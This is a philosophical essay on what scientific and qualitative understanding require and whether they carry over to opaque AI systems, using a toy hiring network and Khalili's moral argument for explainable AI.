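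Khalifa treats Kuhn's scientists in much the same way. A doctor who senses that two diseases are alike may tacitly know the general pattern behind both, for example that an outside agent gets into cells by some pathway and disrupts them. If so, she already has the kind of pattern that explanations use to unify things. If she doesn't know the pattern, a doctor who does know it understands the two diseases better.

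### The falling stones and the fixed fight

Strevens argues that Galileo's thought experiment relies on the physical intuition that tying two stones together with a rope makes no difference to how they fall. If this intuition is part of the correct explanation of why acceleration is independent of mass, then someone who follows the argument grasps part of that explanation. Otherwise, she only has the impression of understanding why.

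Khalifa sees Galileo's argument mainly as a criticism, which shows that a body's mass does not explain how fast it accelerates. Someone who knew what does explain the acceleration could also rule out mass, so she would know both what Galileo's reader knows and the cause.

Lipton's claim about this case seems too strong. Someone who follows Galileo's argument has an excellent reason to believe that acceleration is independent of mass, but a reason to believe something often doesn't explain why it is true. Wilkenfeld (2023), in *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually*, defends Lipton's general point, arguing that knowing why something had to happen is sometimes enough to understand why it actually happened. This is certainly true in some cases. If three children fail to share twenty biscuits equally without breaking any, you understand why as soon as you notice that twenty is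 not a multiple of three. But that seems to be an explanation, even though it mentions no causes, and many philosophers accept non-causal explanations.

The boxing match is a weaker example. Strevens says the spectator only thinks she understands why Able won, because she has the wrong explanation. Khalifa is more generous, and compares her to someone who knows that Jones's education would not have got him his job, but not that the firm hired him for his experience. Her knowledge is worth something, but less than if she also knew about his experience.

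If the spectator wants to understand why Able was bound to win, the deal with Baker is a correct explanation, and she has it. If she wants to understand why Baker was lying on the canvas in the fifth round, the deal is irrelevant. Neither case is an example of understanding something without an explanation of it.

Lipton's examples do not clearly show that someone can understand why something happened without having an explanation of it, unless we insist that explanations must be in words.

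### Understanding a thing, and not just a fact

People also claim to understand things such as atoms, economies and railway networks. This is called objectual understanding. Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that it is possible without an explanation, even if understanding why something happens is not.

On his account, you understand something if and only if you grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations, meaning what it depends on and what depends on it. Effects depend on their causes, but there are other kinds of dependence. Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates' death, though his death did not cause it in the way that poison causes death. The more accurate and comprehensive your model, the better you understand the thing. How good the model must be before we say you understand the thing depends on context. A physician and an ecologist,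 for example, will expect different things of someone who claims to understand human mating.

On this account, a good model shows where there is no dependence as well as where there is. This distinguishes the account from the traditional view, although most explanations also rely on dependence relations. For example, the sun and the moon look almost the same size from Earth, and generations of astronomers suspected a connection. In fact, the sun is about 400 times wider than the moon and about 400 times further away, and these two facts are unrelated. Dellsén thinks that a person who learns this understands the sun and moon better, even though she has learned that one apparent size does not explain the other.

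Dellsén says the same about Galileo's argument. We learn from it one thing that acceleration does not depend on, which improves our understanding of acceleration a little but does not explain why bodies accelerate as they do. He therefore sides with Lipton's critics on understanding why.

Khalifa argues in a later book that philosophers should revise the traditional view but not abandon it. Dellsén reads the book as implying that Galileo's argument gives no understanding, only what Khalifa calls "proto-understanding", because even minimal understanding requires believing some roughly correct explanation. Dellsén finds this requirement too strict.

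Dellsén's other cases include facts that have no explanation. The strength of electromagnetic forces depends on a constant of about 1/137. No accepted theory explains this value, and it may have no explanation. If it has none, he argues, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague who was still looking for an explanation.

Random events may be similar. Suppose an electron has an equal chance of going left or right, and it goes left. Khalifa thinks we can still explain this, because a factor is relevant to why the electron went left rather than right if it changes the probability of its going left. Dellsén replies with an electron that may pass through either of two random processes, each of which sends it left half the time. We then learn that it passed through the first:

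P(left | first process) = P(left) = 0.5.

The probability has not changed, so by Khalifa's test we have learned nothing about why the electron went left rather than right. Dellsén thinks we still understand the event better. Perhaps we do, but an opponent can say that we have explained something else, namely how the electron got where it is.

Dellsén also discusses Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can orbit the nucleus only at certain distances. The model explains why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, but it does not explain the orbits, which Bohr assumed. Yet physicists usually say he improved our understanding of the atom, not only of the light it gives off.

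Strevens could reply that Bohr gave physicists a model to understand *with*. He says similarly that physicists can explain a great deal with general relativity, which has no explanation if it is a fundamental theory, but that nobody understands why it is true. Dellsén accepts that his opponents can reply this way and claims only that his account fits the cases more naturally.

He seems right that explanations are not the whole of understanding a subject, but the people in his examples already have many explanations. A physicist who learns that nothing explains the value of 1/137 can still explain how charges attract and repel, for example. It would be strange to say that someone understands electromagnetism if she knows only that one number has no explanation. So the examples show that a person can come to understand a subject better without gaining a new explanation, but not that she can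 understand it with no explanations at all. Many philosophers, including de Regt, still regard some explanation as necessary.

### Plans as well as descriptions

Pincock and Poznic (2024), in *Non-Representational Models and Objectual Understanding*, agree with Dellsén that grasping a good model of dependencies gives understanding, but disagree that this is the only way to gain it. Engineers also use models as plans.

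Pincock and Poznic illustrate the difference with two lists. A customer carries a list of what to buy, while a store detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, she corrects the list, whereas the customer corrects a mismatch by changing what is in the basket. They call a model that works like the customer's list a "design model".

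A single formula can serve both purposes. Some microorganisms turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methane and water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O.

If the reaction took only three molecules of hydrogen, the formula would be wrong as a description, and a chemist would correct it. But an engineer who is using the formula as a plan and has supplied only three molecules needs to add another. A full plan for a methane plant involves much more, and Pincock and Poznic judge such plans by whether the engineer can use them, whether they make clear how to build the plant, and how good the resulting plant would be. They hold that an engineer who grasps a plan that is good enough in these ways understands the process of producing methane.

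Pincock and Poznic support this with a thought experiment about Larry, who grasps many good models of how something works but has no idea how to make it. He is like a scientist who knows what everything in a baked cake depends on but cannot bake one. They think Larry's understanding improves if someone gives him a good plan.

Larry learns something, but a critic can say that he learns how to make the thing and understands it no better than before. Pincock and Poznic reply that understanding has a practical side as well as a theoretical one, which is roughly what the critic denies, and they admit that they may not persuade everyone. Another problem for their view is someone who bakes an excellent cake by following a recipe, with no idea what the baking powder does. They can say that she does not fully grasp the recipe, because in their view grasping a model includes being able to apply it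 to new cases. But to adapt the recipe when she runs out of eggs, she needs to know what the eggs do, which is the kind of dependency that Dellsén thought essential.

### A recruiter who can predict the scores

Suppose, as before, that a recruiter can usually tell whether an application will score 0.60 or more, but cannot say why. What she understands depends on what she bases her predictions on.

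The toy network's only input is years of experience, and it gives 0.60 or more to applicants with between five and eight years. One recruiter has read so many applications that she responds to length of experience without noticing that she does. Her colleague responds to age. Most applicants started work at 22, so he expects those aged 27 to 30 to pass, and he is usually right. Then a 45-year-old man with six years of experience applies, and the network gives him 0.70. The first recruiter predicts an interview, and her colleague predicts a rejection.

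On any of these accounts, the colleague does not understand why applicants get their scores. He has noticed something that usually goes along with a high score, but he is wrong about what the score depends on.

The first recruiter is a harder case. Lipton could compare her to the scientist who is expert at using a machine, and say that her tacit knowledge of causes gives her understanding without an explanation. Strevens would probably disagree. He allows that people can grasp explanations they cannot state, but grasping is a kind of awareness, and she is not aware that experience affects her predictions, whereas the woman with the orrery at least watched the planets move. On the view in Khalifa's earlier paper, the recruiter would have some understanding, but less than someone who knew that the score falls after six years. On the stricter view in his later book, she has none unless she believes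 something roughly correct about what explains the scores.

On Dellsén's account, someone who can predict a network's scores understands the network if she grasps a model of what the scores depend on, but not if she just reacts to the right feature. He leaves open what grasping involves, so his account does not settle whether she understands. She does not meet Pincock and Poznic's condition by predicting what a network will do, because that condition requires a plan for making one.

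Prediction is therefore evidence of understanding, but it is not enough by itself. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski similarly treats the ability to predict as just one criterion of understanding. He adds that science requires people to make their knowledge explicit. The same requirement makes sense in hiring, because applicants need reasons they can dispute.

If the recruiter could say that the score falls after six years, her explanation would satisfy Strevens even though it isn't technical. He thinks that, other things being equal, a more abstract causal explanation is deeper than a detailed one. So someone can accept his view that understanding why something happens always requires an explanation, and still deny that the explanation must be technical. With a large network, the difficulty is finding a short, true explanation in ordinary words.

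## What is qualitative understanding in science, and does it carry over to machines?

Scientists often need short, true explanations of things that are too complicated to work out in full. A meteorologist cannot solve the equations of the atmosphere in her head, but she may look at a map and see that a storm is about to form. Henk de Regt thinks this kind of insight is central to scientific understanding. De Regt and Dieks set out the theory in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003; published in *Synthese* in 2005), and de Regt revised it in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

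### Two criteria

Like Strevens, de Regt thinks understanding takes more than knowing a correct explanation. De Haro and de Regt (2018) argue in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* that a student who can name the greenhouse effect as the cause of global warming also needs the skill to see what follows from this in particular cases.

De Regt thinks scientists need such skills because theories do not explain anything by themselves. Quantum mechanics, for example, does not directly describe a real hydrogen atom. A physicist has to build a model and decide what to simplify and what to approximate. No fixed rules determine these choices, so she needs a theory she can work with. De Regt defines the intelligibility of a theory as the value scientists attach to the qualities that make it easier to use.

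Scientists differ on which qualities of a theory help them understand it. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics could not provide a picture of what was happening in space and time. Heisenberg thought physicists could do without one. In 1927 he wrote, as quoted in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), that we understand a theory when we can "think through qualitatively its experimental consequences in all simple cases" and have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions.

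De Regt's own test of intelligibility is similar. His theory has two criteria, one for phenomena and one for theories:

1. Scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if there is an explanation of P that rests on an intelligible theory T, agrees with the evidence and is internally consistent.
2. A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations.

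The second criterion uses "if" where the first uses "if and only if", so passing the test shows that a theory is intelligible to someone, but failing it does not show that it is unintelligible to them. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) add in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* that the test mainly suits the mathematical theories of the physical sciences, and that other fields may need other tests.

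### Heating a gas in a closed container

According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of a huge number of particles that fly in all directions and bounce off the walls of their container. The pressure on a wall is the combined effect of these impacts. If you heat the gas, the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. In a rigid, closed container, no particle can escape and the space cannot grow, so the pressure must rise.

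Daniel Bernoulli reasoned in much this way in the eighteenth century. He imagined particles holding up a piston and inferred that hotter particles would strike it more often and push it higher, as Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties* recounts.

The exact calculation is not much longer. Take one particle of mass *m* that moves back and forth at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. Each time it bounces off the right-hand wall its momentum changes by 2*mv*, and it returns to that wall after a time 2*L*/*v*. The average force on the wall is then

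2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*²/*L*.

Adding up the effects of *N* particles moving in three dimensions gives the formula in UCF Pressbooks' *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws*, where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, and the bar marks an average over the particles:

*PV* = ⅓ *Nm* × (average of *v*²), 

with the bar written out here as "average of". The same textbook combines this with the gas law *PV* = *NkT*, in which *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is a constant. Heating a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin (about 27 to 57 °C) therefore raises the pressure by 10 per cent.

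Someone who only has the picture of flying particles cannot calculate the 10 per cent figure. But she can see why the speed enters the formula twice, once because faster particles hit harder and once because they hit more often. She can also answer new questions. If the container shrinks while the temperature stays the same, the particles travel a shorter distance between impacts, so the pressure rises. If one wall is a freely sliding piston, the hot gas can push it outwards, and the pressure need not rise.

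Someone who has read the warning on an aerosol can also predicts, without calculating, that heating a closed container raises the pressure. Unlike her, he has memorised this instead of inferring it from a theory, so he would have to guess about the piston. He does not meet De Regt's second criterion, which concerns the consequences *of a theory*. Neither does a recruiter who can guess a network's scores but does not know what they depend on.

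### Simple pictures of difficult theories

The gas is an easy case because a student can do the exact calculation in a few minutes. Khalili takes two harder cases from de Regt's book. In both, scientists built simple pictures because they could not follow the full calculation.

Computers forecast the weather with calculations that are far too long for a person to follow. To make sense of the results, meteorologists use "PV thinking", where PV stands for potential vorticity. UMass Lowell's *A brief introduction to potential vorticity with no equations* describes this quantity as a "one-stop-shopping variable". In a simplified version, for a column of air,

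potential vorticity = spin ÷ height,

where the spin includes what the column gets from the Earth's rotation. In the absence of friction and heating, the air keeps the same potential vorticity as it moves. So if a column stretches to twice its height, its spin must double, much as a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. A meteorologist who sees that columns of air will stretch over some region can expect stronger rotation there, and perhaps a storm, without solving the equations.

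She also knows when to distrust this picture. Wernli and Gray (2024) explain in *The importance of diabatic processes* that potential vorticity is conserved in the theory of a dry atmosphere. When water vapour condenses into cloud, it releases heat, which can change the potential vorticity of the surrounding air.

De Regt's other example comes from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together into protons and neutrons. Its equations are extremely hard to solve for quarks inside a proton. Physicists therefore devised "bag models", in which the quarks move freely inside a small bag that they cannot leave. Making the bag bigger takes energy, in proportion to its volume. Making it smaller takes energy too, because quantum particles have more energy when they have less room. For a round bag of radius *R*, the simplest version of the model gives a total energy of

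*E* = (4/3)π*BR*³ + *C*/*R*,

where *B* is the energy cost of each unit of volume and *C* depends on the quarks. The first term is huge for a large bag and the second is huge for a tiny one, so the energy is lowest somewhere in between. A physicist can see from this, without working out the size, that a proton must have one. She can also see that a higher *B* would make the proton smaller. But the model assumes that quarks cannot leave the bag, so it does not explain why nobody ever finds a quark on its own.

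### What the theory does not give up

De Regt can easily be read as describing understanding without explanation, since people who can see the consequences of a theory at a glance may not seem to need anything else. Some statements of his account encourage this reading. For example, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), which considers whether AI systems could become scientists that understand things, simplifies the first criterion to say that a phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it, without using the word "explanation".

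Explanation does appear in the 2017 criterion, which De Haro and de Regt describe as a strong revision of the 2005 one. In this version, understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it. Intelligibility is a further condition, and de Regt's argument for it also depends on explanation. According to the review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument is that science aims at correct explanations, scientists can construct them only with theories they find intelligible, and so science needs intelligible theories. If science did not aim to explain anything, this argument would give scientists no reason to seek qualitative insight.

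De Regt therefore requires an explanation but not exact calculation. In the gas example, the person who sees that the pressure must rise can explain why without using numbers.

It is less clear how good an explanation has to be. The same reviewer complains that de Regt never says what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory, except that it does not always mean deriving one from the other. De Regt even accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow can explain the height of the flagpole that casts it. Most people would say this gets things backwards. Similarly, a rejected job applicant who is told "You must lack experience, because your score was low" still does not know why her score was low.

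The reviewer also worries about just-so stories, which people make up after the event to fit the facts. Such a story may be consistent and fit the evidence, yet explain nothing. The danger is smaller in physics, because scientists have usually tested a theory on many other phenomena before they use it to explain a new one. An employer who makes up a story about its hiring network has no such theory to check it against.

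Mieke Boon, a philosopher of the engineering sciences, makes a different criticism. De Jong and De Haro report in *Technological Understanding* that she thinks intelligibility is better defined as the ability to use a theory in reasoning to solve relevant problems. For example, an engineer designing a boiler has to decide how thick its walls should be, and seeing that heat raises the pressure doesn't help her much.

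De Regt can accept most of Boon's criticism. He defines intelligibility by what makes a theory easier to use, and he offers recognising a theory's consequences as only one test of it. The criticism applies more to people who treat that test as the definition. De Jong and De Haro come close to this when they summarise scientific understanding itself as qualitative insight into a theory's consequences. Their summary also leaves out the explanation.

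Solving problems is also an imperfect test of understanding. A technician may choose the right thickness for the boiler by putting numbers into a formula, without knowing why a hotter gas needs a stronger wall. Whether he meets Boon's definition depends on how much thinking "reasoning" requires.

### From theories to artefacts

De Regt and colleagues already apply the second criterion to some computer programs. When a massive black hole tears a star apart, the signals that reach Earth sometimes contain visible and ultraviolet light, which is puzzling. Price and colleagues simulated such an event in 2024. They used general relativity to calculate how the gas would move, and made assumptions about the star's structure and how the gas gives off light. In the simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the star, with a surface at the right temperature to produce this light.

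Astrophysicists who write such a program know the physics they put into it, but often cannot tell which part produced a given result. According to de Regt and colleagues, the simulation is intelligible to astrophysicists if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences. Some do this by picturing how the system develops, and others prefer a mathematical derivation.

In a paper that *Synthese* accepted in February 2026, De Jong and De Haro extend the theory from science to technology in general. They compare an artefact to a theory because people use both as tools. A physicist uses a theory to explain something, and a doctor uses a scanner to examine a patient.

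They define a technological artefact *t* as a designed object with three elements, ⟨*X*, *P*, *a*⟩. In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, the physical structure *X* includes the magnets and coils. The phenomenon *P* is what this structure produces, here the image as a physical object before anyone interprets it. The direct aim *a* is to produce medical images that meet certain specifications. This serves the ultimate aim *A* of examining the inside of the body without cutting it open. The ultimate aim is not part of the artefact, because people may use the same machine for other purposes.

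Technological understanding, on their account, is the ability to recognise how one can achieve a practical aim by using an artefact. They state two criteria, modelled on de Regt's:

1. People technologically understand an aim *A* if they can realise it by using a technological artefact *t*.
2. An artefact *t* is intelligible for a subject *S*, in a context *C*, if *S* can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of *t*'s operations without actually performing them.

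For example, a radiologist can tell how changing a scanner's settings will change the image without having to run every possible scan. Most of her patients cannot, so the scanner is intelligible to her but not to them. An umbrella is intelligible to nearly everyone, because we know it will keep us dry in a shower but be less useful in a strong wind. The follow-up paper *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats this ability to say what would happen in other circumstances as a way to assess how well different kinds of user understand a technology.

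It is a little odd to say that a doctor understands the *aim* of examining a patient, when the question is whether she understands the scanner. De Jong and De Haro allow that this may informally be called "understanding a technology". A more serious worry is that the first criterion is too easy to meet. Someone who gets coffee by pressing the right button on a coffee machine has realised her aim by using an artefact. De Jong and De Haro can reply that using an artefact also requires it to be intelligible to the user, so she should be able to foresee what will happen if the water tank is empty.

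This account also gives explanation a role. De Jong and De Haro think that technological understanding involves reasoning about causes, and that even an ordinary user must be able to explain how to get from the input to the result she wants, if only by showing someone. They also claim that people who exploit a phenomenon always rely on some explanation of it, whether or not they state it. For example, the people who designed the coffee machine knew why water boils, even though the coffee drinker may not.

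### When nobody designed the inner workings

That last claim is hard to apply to a neural network. De Jong and De Haro treat software as part of an artefact's physical structure because it always runs on something physical, but they focus on the design of material things. They believe their framework could also cover software engineering and similar work "with appropriate modifications".

The criterion of intelligibility needs little change to apply to people who only use a network. Suppose a recruiter can tell, without running the toy hiring network, that an applicant with nine years of experience will score lower than one with six. She has then recognised one of the network's consequences, whether engineers chose the weights or a training procedure found them.

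De Jong and De Haro hold that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding, because a designer must be able to reason about how changing an artefact's structure would change what it does. They give the quantum computer as an example of failure. Physicists know a good deal about the quantum phenomena involved, but de Jong and De Haro judge that nobody has yet found a structure that uses them well enough. A large neural network presents the opposite problem, because it works, sometimes very well, although its makers did not choose its weights.

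One could conclude that people can make a successful artefact without understanding it. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. De Jong and De Haro might answer that the brewers had a simple explanation, for instance that the foam from the last batch starts the next one.

A similar answer seems the better one for networks. The makers designed the training procedure and chose the examples, and they understand quite a lot about both. For example, they can foresee that adding more applicants who trained abroad to the training examples will probably make the network's scores for such applicants more accurate. So they have some qualitative understanding of how to produce a good network, even if they have very little understanding of how the finished network arrives at a score.

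De Regt's criteria are also hard to apply to a network because it does not come with a theory. The nearest thing is the complete list of its weights and connections. With the toy network, one can reason from these much as one reasons about the gas. Once an applicant has more than six years of experience, each further year adds 0.10 to the score through the first neuron and takes away 0.15 through the second, so the score must fall. One can see that it falls, and why, without calculating any scores. Nobody can reason like this about billions of weights, so people need a simpler picture of the network.

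Khalili compares methods of explainable AI to PV thinking for this reason, while warning that not every part of de Regt's theory will apply to AI. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the methods look better than they are. Meteorologists can derive the conservation of potential vorticity from the equations of the atmosphere, given certain assumptions, so they know that the rule may fail when clouds form. An employer that forms a simple picture of its network by looking at past scores has no comparable way to know where the picture will fail.

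Bag models are a closer match. Physicists did not derive the bag from quantum chromodynamics, and they judge the models largely by comparing their predictions with measurements. An employer can check its picture of the network against new scores in the same way. However, measurements of some protons are excellent evidence about the rest because all protons are alike. Applicants differ from one another, so the employer's check has the same weakness as any other track record.

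Suppose a recruiter believes that the toy network always gives a higher score for more experience, and all her applicants so far have had less than six years of it. She has correctly predicted the direction of every difference in their scores, and her explanation is true of all of them. Whether the network is intelligible to her depends on whether the fall in scores after six years is one of its "characteristic" consequences. Physicists can usually agree on the characteristic consequences of a theory because they learned it from the same textbook problems. There are no textbook problems for a hiring network, and the fall matters to an applicant with nine years of experience.

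## What do the people affected by an opaque system need to understand?

A recruiter may never notice that the toy network's scores fall after six years of experience, but the applicant with nine years misses out on an interview because of the drop. Khalili is mainly concerned with people in her position. He wants them to have a qualitative understanding of AI systems for moral reasons. He thinks people who stop caring why such systems decide as they do also lose some of their moral sensitivity.

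### The argument against opaque decisions

Khalili's argument has two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems suit users who do not care about understanding the decisions that these systems make about their lives.
2. People who do not care about understanding such decisions do not realise their moral capacity.
3. Therefore, opaque AI systems suit users who do not realise their moral capacity.

He adds that these systems are inappropriate for people who make it a priority to realise that capacity.

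The first premise relies on the philosopher Hans Radder's definition of a technology as a system that people make for some purpose and that works with a certain degree of stability and reproducibility. It can only work this way if the people around it behave suitably. Traffic lights, for example, are useless where drivers ignore them. Khalili applies this to opaque AI. People usually want reasons for decisions that affect them, but nobody can give them the reasons for an opaque system's decisions. If the intended users won't use the system without those reasons, it cannot serve its purpose, so it works best among people who don't ask for them.

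Khalili also draws on Michel Foucault, who argued that power shapes people partly through the objects they live with. One of Foucault's examples is the Panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so learn to police themselves. Khalili thinks AI systems can shape people too, because the systems are so efficient that people willingly hand their reasoning over to them.

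The second premise comes from Shannon Vallor's work on the virtues people need to live well with new technologies. One of these is "moral perspective", a settled tendency to notice what matters morally and to understand how it fits into the whole situation. For example, a manager with moral perspective notices that an applicant spent three years caring for a sick parent, and understands how this bears on the gap in the applicant's CV. Khalili argues that someone who does not care about the reasons for decisions lacks this virtue. Following Vallor, he also holds that such a person cannot practise other virtues, such as justice and honesty.

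Vallor has warned that people have less and less room for moral reasons as algorithms become more powerful. Khalili also claims that people who live with less room for moral reasons become less morally sensitive.

He objects to opaque systems in decisions where understanding matters morally, such as hiring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. Other opaque technology can be harmless. Hardly anyone understands how an LED screen works, but this does no harm because people do not use screens to make their decisions.

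### Does opacity make people indifferent?

Lifts suit people who don't care about their fitness, but that doesn't make them unsuitable for athletes. Similarly, opaque systems may suit both people who don't care about reasons and people who do. If the first premise means only that people who don't care about reasons can use opaque systems without trouble, it gives nobody else a reason to avoid them.

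The argument therefore needs a stronger premise. *Unintelligible Artificial Intelligence and Virtue Ethics*, a conference abstract by Khalili (2023), offers one candidate, claiming that such technologies "have the potential to require" indifference. Radder's account does not establish this, because it concerns how people behave, not what they care about. A driver can resent every red light as long as she stops. A recruiter can care a great deal about why the network gives the scores it does and still follow them because her manager told her to. The employer needs even less from the applicants. If one asks why she scored 0.52, the employer can ignore her email and keep using the network.

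A third possibility is that living with opaque systems gradually makes people indifferent. The comparison with Foucault suggests this, and it would be a serious charge. But this is an empirical claim, and Khalili supports it with philosophical argument, not observation. Opaque systems might even have the opposite effect, since people may complain more about a rejection nobody can explain than about one with a dull explanation.

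An imaginary case in *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) suggests a better defence. An AI system rejects a very highly qualified man's job application. Surprised and a little angry, he asks the company for an explanation, and then asks again. The staff tell him that the system weighs a massive number of data points, but that nobody can say which ones or how. Rebera and colleagues think he is at risk of "hermeneutic harm", the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of something in one's life, though they note that he might just let the matter drop.

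The man gets nothing for his questions except more frustration. If he had shrugged and moved on, he would have been spared this. So opaque systems may discourage people from caring about reasons, even if they do not require anyone to be indifferent. On this basis, one can restate Khalili's argument:

1. When nobody can explain an opaque system's decision, people who ask about it get no answer, and some of them suffer.
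2. People who have this experience often enough tend to stop asking.
3. People develop practical wisdom partly by asking for reasons and judging them.
4. Therefore, widespread use of opaque systems in important decisions is likely to weaken people's practical wisdom.

The second step still needs evidence, and whether it is true probably depends on how common opaque decisions become. One unexplained rejection will hardly change anyone's character if banks, schools and other employers explain their decisions. If most of them stop, the "indifferent" society that Khalili fears becomes more plausible.

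The restated conclusion is also weaker than the original. It gives a reason against using opaque systems, but other reasons can outweigh it. An opaque diagnostic system that saves many lives, for example, may be worth using despite a slight loss of practical wisdom.

### Caring about reasons that nobody can give

The second premise is plausible if it is about people who do not *care* about understanding important decisions. But Khalili also says that people who *lack* adequate understanding cannot cultivate the virtues, which is a much stronger claim. The rejected man cares very much and still does not understand. It would be odd to say that the company's software has made him incapable of honesty or kindness.

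Virtue ethics can also support the use of opaque systems. Wood and Rebera argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with good character and judgement can use such systems responsibly, provided they know enough about what the systems do. In one of their examples, an opaque system used by security services flags a man as a threat. The operator reviews the video, sees that he has no weapon, and realises the system has made a mistake. She doesn't know why it flagged him, but she has noticed what matters morally and acted on it. This is very close to the moral perspective that Khalili values.

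The two positions are more compatible than they look. The operator doesn't need the system's reasons because she can watch the video herself and the decision is hers, whereas the person it flagged can neither check the video nor make the decision. Wood and Rebera accept that opacity becomes more dangerous when a system acts without a human in between, and they suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. A recruiter who has to second-guess 400 scores a day will probably begin to accept them without question, and will then resemble the indifferent user in Khalili's argument.

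Perhaps the applicant's complaint does not depend on anyone's character. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. On this view, an employer can wrong an applicant who never asks why it rejected her and whose character does not change. This seems to explain more directly what is wrong with the rejection. Khalili's argument has an advantage when people choose an opaque system for themselves, as with a dating app, because it is less obvious that anyone has failed in a duty to them.

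### Is an explanation valuable in itself?

Suppose the employer explains the applicant's score only after it has filled the job and gone out of business. Is the explanation still worth having if she can no longer use it to get hired or to change the system?

Nathan Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations are valuable in themselves, as well as for the other values they can promote, such as fairness and accountability. His reason is that systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanizing. As Khalili summarises his arguments, such systems threaten people's participation in decisions, their knowledge of how AI influences them, and their opportunity to actualise themselves by making decisions.

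Khalili agrees with much of this, and the point about self-actualisation is close to his own. But he denies that an explanation can be valuable regardless of how people use it. If terrorists use an explanation to plan an attack, it is not good merely because it lets them participate more fully in their decisions. In his view, AI technologies are valuable only as instruments, when they support some moral value in the context where people use them.

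The terrorist example does not refute Colaner, because something can be valuable in itself and still do more harm than good. Many people think friendship is valuable in itself, even though a friendship between two burglars may lead to more burglaries.

Khalili's argument also seems to give understanding more than instrumental value. The applicant exercises her moral capacity in the act of reading the late explanation and judging whether the employer treated her fairly, whereas a fairer hiring process would be a separate, later benefit. So Khalili could agree with Colaner that the explanation is worth having, while insisting that the software that produced it is only a tool.

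### Khalili's proposal

Khalili thinks we understand an AI technology qualitatively when our understanding does not depend on the computations inside it. Developers need some qualitative sense of how the system produces its outputs. End users need to understand how the technology will affect their actions and plans, including its morally relevant consequences, so that they can judge whether it is a good means to a good end.

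He allows that people may reach this understanding in different ways, such as by reasoning about causes, using a diagram of the important mechanisms, or noticing that the system resembles something they already understand. He sees no need to describe the system as if it had beliefs or intentions.

A qualitative explanation, in the sense used here, can still be technical. For example, an engineer can compare the effects of the toy network's two neurons and so see why its scores fall after six years. Khalili expects that developers may need explanations in technical terms, whereas end users typically prefer explanations without them.

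One of Khalili's examples comes from Iran, where the Ministry of Science, Research and Technology planned to use AI in recruiting university staff. An official said the system would prevent arbitrary judgements. Khalili finds it unclear how it would do so, and warns that AI may even reinforce bias. He thinks applicants need to know what helps or hurts their chances, and also whether the weight given to each characteristic suits the job.

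His other main example comes from "Hang the DJ", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Amy and Frank use a dating system that puts people into a series of relationships, each with an expiry date, until it finds their ultimate partner. When they ask about its decisions, it tells them only that everything happens for a reason.

Khalili writes three better answers. One is the warning to the couple who disagree about children, which adds that similar couples have not settled such disagreements amicably. Another advises the user to stay because the partners' plans and ways of solving conflicts fit together, and similar couples have been happy for many years. The third is less certain and asks the user to consider three questions, including whether she has a realistic plan for growing together with her partner.

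The user can accept the advice, reject it or follow part of it. Khalili thinks that a user who engages with the advice in this way realises her capacity for understanding. *Critical Engagement* (2025) similarly argues that doctors who understand how a model arrives at its recommendations can engage with it critically when deciding whether to change their own judgement, and so improve their practice.

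### Consequences and reasons

Khalili discusses the consequences of using a system together with the reasons for its decisions, but a person can know one without the other. An applicant may know that a score below 0.60 means no interview and that she must wait a year before applying again, without knowing why she scored so low. Another may know exactly why she scored low, but not that the employer shares its scores with forty other firms.

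Sometimes a person can learn from a single fact both why they were rejected and what to do about it. Suppose the employer tells an applicant with four years of experience that the toy network would have given her 0.60 if she had five. She then knows why she failed and that she should wait a year.

The applicant with nine years of experience would have scored 0.60 with eight. This explains her rejection just as well, but she cannot reduce her experience. She can object that an employer should not mark people down for having too much of it. To make this objection, she needs to know the reason for her score, not only its consequences for her.

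Two of Khalili's three sample answers plainly give reasons, so the understanding they provide is explanatory even though it is non-technical.

He cannot consistently give up reasons, because his objection to opaque systems is that their users stop caring about the *reasons* for decisions. If a dating app told Amy exactly how long each relationship would last and what she would be doing afterwards, she would know a lot about the app's consequences for her life. But she would have no reasons to assess, so his objection would still apply.

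The answer with three questions is a harder case. An advice columnist could ask almost any couple the same questions without looking at their data. The questions may help the user understand her relationship better, but she learns very little from them about why the app gave her that advice.

### Making peace with a decision

People affected by a decision may also want to make sense of it, which does not require an explanation. According to Rebera and colleagues, people make sense of an event by reconciling it with what they expected, revising either their account of what happened or their expectations. Explanations often help, but sometimes it is enough to call the event bad luck. It is not very important that the account is true, as long as it is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs.

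This is probably the best candidate for a non-explanatory understanding that affected people could want. For Khalili's purposes, though, it would be a poor substitute for reasons. Suppose the employer tells the applicant with nine years of experience that there were many strong candidates. She finds this plausible and comforting, so she accepts it and moves on. She never learns that the network marked her down for her experience, so she never asks whether it should have.

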